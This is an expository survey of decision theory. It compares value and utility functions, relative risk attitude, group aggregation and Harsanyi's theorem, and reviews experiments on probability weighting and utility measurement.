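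That explanation is possible, but without a separate measurement of how he values racing success, it could fit almost anything he did on the track. It does show why a weak correlation between people's risk-taking in two domains doesn't refute a common attitude. The correlation compares values of r, which depend on the value function in each domain.

### When attributes interact

Fleisher objects that Dyer and Sarin's treatment either considers outcomes with a single attribute or assumes that attributes combine additively. She derives how u must relate to v when each is either additive or multiplicative. In the table, λ is the interaction constant of v, as before, and k is the corresponding constant of u. Both u and v range from 0 to 1. Differentiating each relation gives the last column.

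| Form of v | Form of u | Relation between them | r_v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Additive | u = v | 0 |
| Additive | Multiplicative | 1 + ku = (1 + k)^v | −ln(1 + k) |
| Multiplicative | Additive | u = ln(1 + λv)/ln(1 + λ) | λ/(1 + λv) |
| Multiplicative | Multiplicative | 1 + ku = (1 + λv)^c, where c = ln(1 + k)/ln(1 + λ) | (1 − c)λ/(1 + λv) |

If u and v are both additive, u must be a linear function of v. The same argument shows that v is a linear function of the additive ranking function under difference independence.

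If v is additive and u is multiplicative, Bell and Raiffa's exponential form follows without needing their argument. If v is multiplicative and u is either additive or multiplicative, r_v changes with v unless the person is relatively risk neutral. An analyst who finds that attributes interact under certainty therefore can't assign the person a constant, non-neutral relative risk attitude and also keep u in one of those two standard forms.

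Fleisher's relations also show why k is hard to interpret alone. A person with a positive k prefers two attributes to succeed or fail together, like the farm manager with his grain and pest control. This may be because the attributes are complements or because she likes risk. In the earlier case, two attributes each have a weight of 0.4 in v, and λ = 1.25. If the person is relatively risk neutral, u equals v and she shares the manager's preference. If she is risk averse enough for u to be additive, an outcome with one good attribute, worth 0.4 on v, has a utility of ln 1.5/ln 2.25 = 0.5. The even-chance lottery in which both are good or both are bad has the same expected utility, so she is indifferent. An observer could conclude from her lottery choices alone that the attributes don't interact, although they are complements for her when outcomes are certain.

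### Groups, and what looks like a taste for equality

The same algebra applies to a group if people take the place of attributes. Dyer and Sarin consider one rule that combines the members' value functions to rank sure outcomes, and another that combines their utility functions to rank lotteries. In *Group Preference Aggregation Rules Based on Strength of Preference* (1979), they had worked out the connection between the two rules. A sure outcome is a lottery with one prize, so both rules must rank sure outcomes the same way.

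Suppose both rules are additive, and the group consists of Ruth and Paul. Giving Paul four oranges when he has none exactly makes up for some loss to Ruth. Four is his equal difference point, so under the riskless rule, raising him from four to eight makes up for the same loss. Both trades must also balance under the risky rule, so the two steps must be equal in Paul's utility. His certainty equivalent for the coin flip would then have to be four, but it is three. A group therefore cannot use both additive rules if it includes Paul or anyone else who is not relatively risk neutral.

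More generally, if each rule is additive or multiplicative, every member must be relatively risk averse when λ > k, neutral when λ = k and prone when λ < k. Since λ and k are the same for the whole group, a relatively risk averse member and a relatively risk prone one can't both satisfy the rules. Dyer and Sarin add that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

In 1955, Harsanyi published a theorem that social utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities if society and its members all obey expected utility theory and society is indifferent whenever every member is. Reading that sum as a total of well-being requires each member's risky utility function u to coincide with their measurable value function v. Dyer and Sarin call this condition, relative risk neutrality, "an extremely strong requirement", whereas Harsanyi held that a person's attitude to risk should not influence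 the utilities in the sum.

If members of a society are relatively risk averse, their utility rises more slowly as value increases, so a given gain in value adds more to the sum of utilities when it goes to someone badly off. Dietrich (2026) argues in *Welfare vs. Utility* that once welfare and utility are separated, Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off count for more. In his view, the utilitarian reading assumes that society is neutral to risks in welfare and so overrides people's own attitudes to those risks. He proposes that society adopt their average attitude instead.

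Dyer and Sarin also question how others inferred that a group cares about equality. One lottery gives two people an even chance of both getting their best outcome or both getting their worst. In a second lottery, a coin decides which of them gets the best outcome and which gets the worst. Each person's chances are the same in both lotteries, but only the first guarantees that they end up equal. Harsanyi attributed a group's preference for the first lottery entirely to its concern for equal results, as did Keeney and Kirkwood (1975) in *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions*.

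But if each person's best outcome has a value of 1 and the worst 0, the first lottery yields a total value of 2 or 0, while the second always yields 1. A risk-seeking group that cares only about the total, not about equality, would choose the first lottery.

Choices between sure outcomes can separate the two motives. With equal weights, a group with λ = 0 is indifferent between giving each person a value of one half and giving one person everything and the other nothing. A group that prefers the equal division has a positive λ, so a concern for equality may help explain its choice of lottery. The test assumes that one half on Ruth's scale is comparable to one half on Paul's, which neither person's answers about their own preferences can establish.

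## Experiments that measured both functions

Dyer and Sarin left two conjectures for experimenters to test. The first is that value functions are s-shaped around the status quo while relative risk attitude stays constant. The second is that a person acting in one role has the same relative risk attitude on every attribute.

An experimenter can test the s-shape conjecture by measuring a person's utility function u and value function v on both sides of the status quo and plotting one against the other. If relative risk attitude is constant, the plot is a straight line or a single exponential curve. A plot that bends one way for losses and the other way for gains would count against the conjecture. So would finding that someone's utility function is s-shaped but their value function is not.

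Comparing attributes is harder, because a person with a single relative risk attitude can have a different exponent ρ for each attribute, as the car buyer did. A difference in the sign of ρ is stronger evidence against a single attitude, because if values add, a person with one attitude cannot be relatively risk averse about salary and relatively risk prone about location.

### Do the two functions differ?

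Early measurements on small groups suggested that u and v do not always coincide. If they did, everyone would be relatively risk neutral and both conjectures would be trivial. Fleisher reports that the psychologist Amos Tversky measured both functions for eleven people in 1967 and found that the functions were not linearly related, even for fairly trivial outcomes. The economist Maurice Allais published functions for four people from a 1952 experiment, and u differed from v for all four. Fischer (1977) found that the functions were not linearly related for five of ten subjects in a job-choice problem.

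Currim and Sarin (1984), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Multiattribute Consumer Preference Models*, also used job choices. They fitted value functions for decisions under certainty and utility functions for decisions under uncertainty. According to Fleisher, u and v differed for 30 of their 43 subjects.

Any two measured curves will differ a little because people's answers are imprecise. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards argued in 1986 that this imprecision is larger than any real difference between value and utility. Klimack (2002), in *Robustness of Multiple Objective Decision Analysis Preference Functions*, tested this on military decisions and found that the gap between u and v was significantly larger than the error in eliciting them. Risk attitudes in his data generally varied over the range of an attribute and from one attribute to another, which is evidence against both conjectures.

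### Is relative risk attitude stable?

Krzysztofowicz (1983), in *Strength of preference and risk attitude in utility measurement*, measured both functions with six water-resource experts. As Fleisher describes it, the experts considered how much water to promise from a reservoir when the season's supply was uncertain. Krzysztofowicz obtained one value function from their strength of preference in a scenario where supply matched the plan. He then obtained two utility functions for water received, one after a very low forecast and a low promised release, and the other after a very high forecast and a high promised release.

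A constant relative risk attitude fitted the experts' answers within each decision, but only three of the six had the same attitude in both decisions. The other three switched between relative risk aversion and relative risk proneness, although their role and the attribute had not changed.

Fleisher objects that the two decisions framed the same outcomes differently. Extra water looks like a gain after a low promise, while a shortfall looks like a loss after a high one. People often avoid risk when they think about gains and seek it when they think about losses. Her objection also raises a problem for any test of the s-shape conjecture. If the curvature of v changes at the promised release, Krzysztofowicz needed a separate value function for each promise. With only one, any change in v between the decisions would look like a change in relative risk attitude.

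Keller (1985), in *An empirical investigation of relative risk aversion*, compared u and v in 29 cases. She found that they were the same in three cases and that ten showed relative risk aversion. She also fitted several curves to the relation between u and v. Klimack reports how many cases each curve fitted best, but he lists a straight line for only one case, while Keller found u and v equal in three.

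| Relation between u and v | Cases | Relative risk attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | Neutral |
| Exponential | 9 | Constant |
| Power, u = v^c | 4 | Weaker at higher values |
| Logarithmic | 3 | Averse, but less so at higher values |
| No acceptable fit | 12 | Unclear |

A constant attitude fit ten of the 29 cases acceptably, meaning with a typical error below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is therefore a reasonable model for some people but a poor general assumption.

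Keller also found that a person's relative risk attitude differed across attributes, though according to Klimack she called this finding preliminary. It is the most direct evidence against a single attitude in each role, and differences in weight can't explain it if people changed from averse to prone.

### Farmers over two years

Smidts studied a much larger sample, 253 farmers who faced uncertain prices, and measured both functions in two consecutive years. He assessed u with standard lotteries and with conjoint measurement, which infers preferences from judgments about combinations of attributes. He assessed v by midvalue splitting and by direct rating. The farmers' answers favoured an exponential relation between u and v over a linear one. *Decision making under risk* (Smidts 1990) describes the method in more detail.

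Most of the farmers were relatively risk prone, but Smidts found that only a small percentage were even slightly risk seeking when judged by the curvature of u alone. These findings are compatible because u can be concave but less concave than v, as it was for the person with v = √x and u = x^0.75.

On average, relative risk attitude did not change significantly between the years. But individual farmers' measures in one year only weakly predicted their measures in the next. The correlations between years for u and v ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, so at best one year's answers accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the other's. Correlations between different methods of measuring the same function were similarly low, from 0.15 to 0.49.

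Much of this instability probably comes from measurement error rather than real changes in the farmers' attitudes. When Smidts used a statistical model to separate that error from the underlying trait, the correlation between years rose to 0.82 for risk attitude and 0.61 for strength of preference. But relative risk attitude compares the two curves, so it includes the errors in both, and an analyst would have little reason to trust a single measurement of it for one farmer.

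### Which utility function?

All these studies assume that a person has one utility function. In 1983 Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville reported evidence against this. According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, they found that utility functions from different lottery methods differed from one another as much as they differed from riskless judgments. A gap between u and v might therefore reflect the choice of lottery questions rather than a special attitude to risk.

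McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, list several faults in the standard methods of measuring utility. The resulting utility curve depends on which probabilities the analyst uses, and because each answer feeds into the next question, an early error can grow. They propose comparing lotteries with other lotteries instead of with sure amounts, because people seem especially drawn to certainty.

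The two most common procedures for measuring utility also give different results. An analyst can fix a lottery and ask for its certainty equivalent, or fix the sure amount and ask what probability of the better prize would make the lottery just as good. Under expected utility, both should give the same curve. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked the same people both kinds of question, and the probability questions gave systematically higher utilities. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, cite a study in which the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the procedure.

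### Probability weighting

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers an explanation. People act as if they replaced each probability p with a weight w(p). If a lottery gives a gain x with probability p and a smaller gain y otherwise, its value is

w(p)U(x) + (1 − w(p))U(y).

Expected utility is the special case in which w(p) = p. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed the formula

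w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and estimated a median γ of 0.61 for gains. With that value, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A chance of one in ten gets a weight of 0.19, and an even chance gets 0.42. One in three hardly changes, at 0.34, but two in three falls to 0.51.

Someone who weights chances this way and values every orange equally finds a one-in-three chance of eight oranges as good as 2.7 oranges for certain, which is the gamble's average. An analyst who assumes expected utility will conclude that her utility function is linear. But she finds a two-in-three chance of eight oranges only as good as 4.1 for certain, although the average is 5.3, and from this answer the analyst will conclude that her utility function is sharply concave.

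Paul's caution could have the same source. If he gives an even chance a weight of 0.375, he will find the coin flip as good as three oranges, and his U(3) will be 0.375, the same as his v(3). The apparent difference between his utility and value then comes from the difference between w(½) and ½. Wakker had proposed this separation in 1994, with the utility function representing diminishing value and the weights representing the attitude to chance.

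### Four measurements of the same curve

Abdellaoui and colleagues tested the idea on 50 economics students in France, then dropped three who gave erratic answers. The amounts of money were large and hypothetical, starting at 5,000 francs, or about $850.

Their tradeoff method compares two lotteries. One gives a one-in-three chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise 2,000. The other gives a one-in-three chance of a larger amount, t₁, and otherwise only 1,000. The student chooses between them until the experimenter finds the t₁ that makes them equally good. At that point

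w(⅓)[U(t₁) − U(5,000)] = (1 − w(⅓))[U(2,000) − U(1,000)].

The experimenter then replaces 5,000 with t₁ to find t₂, and continues up to t₆. The right-hand side never changes, so all six steps are equal in utility, whatever weight the student gives to a probability of one in three.

The strength-of-preference method used no lotteries. The experimenters asked students which amount would be as large an improvement over t₁ as t₁ was over 5,000 francs, and built a second series this way. The sixth amount averaged 30,161 francs, compared with 26,810 under the tradeoff method. Each of the five judged amounts was higher on average than its counterpart, but none of the differences was statistically significant (p-values from 0.12 to 0.21). Abdellaoui and colleagues suspect that students gave too much weight to the first step because they kept comparing later steps with it.

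The experimenters also asked 34 of the students for certainty equivalents, using lotteries with either a one-in-three or a two-in-three chance of the better prize. They fitted a power function to each student's answers, and the table shows the median exponent. An exponent of 1 gives a straight line, and lower exponents give more concave curves.

| Method | Assuming expected utility | With typical probability weights |
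|---|---|---|
| Tradeoffs between lotteries | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Strength of preference | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Certainty equivalents, one in three | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Certainty equivalents, two in three | −0.33 | 0.77 |

Only the last row changes, because the tradeoff method cancels the weights, direct judgments involve no probabilities, and w(⅓) is close to ⅓. Under expected utility, the sure amount equivalent to a two-in-three chance of t₆ should be t₄, which averaged about 18,000 francs, but the students' answers averaged about 13,300. With w(⅔) = 0.51, the predicted amount drops to just above t₃, which averaged about 14,200.

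The four methods gave significantly different curves under expected utility (F(3, 99) = 6.39, p = 0.001), but not when the weights were included (F(3, 99) = 0.63, p = 0.6). Abdellaoui and colleagues report that Stalmeier and Bezembinder found similar agreement in 1999 for the proportion of time a person suffers from migraine.

This is good evidence that probability weighting can create a gap between u and v, but weaker evidence that no gap remains. The experiment detected the very large discrepancy in the last row, but with 34 or 47 students it could have missed a smaller one. The experimenters also gave everyone the same weighting function and compared group averages, in which differences could cancel if some students were relatively risk averse and others relatively risk prone, as Smidts found among his farmers. Their analyses of individual students produced no significant results.

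The explanation is also difficult to extend to those farmers because typical weighting at even odds makes people look more cautious than their value functions imply, while most of the farmers looked less cautious. If the standard lotteries used even odds, correcting for typical weights would make u straighter still and widen the gap between u and the value function.

### Later tests

Bleichrodt and colleagues measured the utility of health states with five lottery methods. Three compared a sure outcome with a lottery, and two compared one lottery with another. Under expected utility, the three methods with a sure outcome disagreed with one another and gave higher utilities than the other two. Prospect theory reduced these inconsistencies but did not eliminate them. It made no improvement for the methods that compared two lotteries, because expected utility already did well there. An analyst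 could therefore avoid much of the inconsistency by comparing lotteries only with other lotteries, much as McCord and de Neufville had recommended.

Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, also found that expected utility works well except near certainty, where it failed for about 40 per cent of their subjects. But they found strong evidence against prospect theory's probability weights, and they preferred a simpler model in which people have a direct preference for certainty. They call it a u-v model, although its v does not come from judgments about the size of improvements.

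If they are right, Abdellaoui and colleagues may have been wrong about why their correction works. But a general preference for certainty should also have lowered the certainty equivalents for one-in-three lotteries, and those agreed reasonably well with the tradeoff method.

### Describing choices and giving advice

Decision analysts often defend expected utility as a rule for how people ought to choose, but Bleichrodt and colleagues argue that measuring a client's utility still requires describing how the client actually chooses. If Paul's answer about the coin flip reflects a weight of 0.375 on an even chance, an analyst who assumes expected utility will record u(3) as 0.5 and carry that error into every later recommendation. With the corrected figure of 0.375, the analyst would advise Paul to take the flip rather than three oranges.

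This advice assumes that Paul would regard his weighting as a mistake. But he might understand the odds and still prefer not to gamble, which expected utility permits. It requires a single utility function u to account for his choices at every probability, but u has to match v only if he also accepts Sarin's assumption about strength of preference between acts. An analyst could ask Paul about one-in-three and two-in-three chances and see whether a single u fits all his answers. The French students' answers failed this test on average, so their results can't show whether u and v would match for people who pass it.
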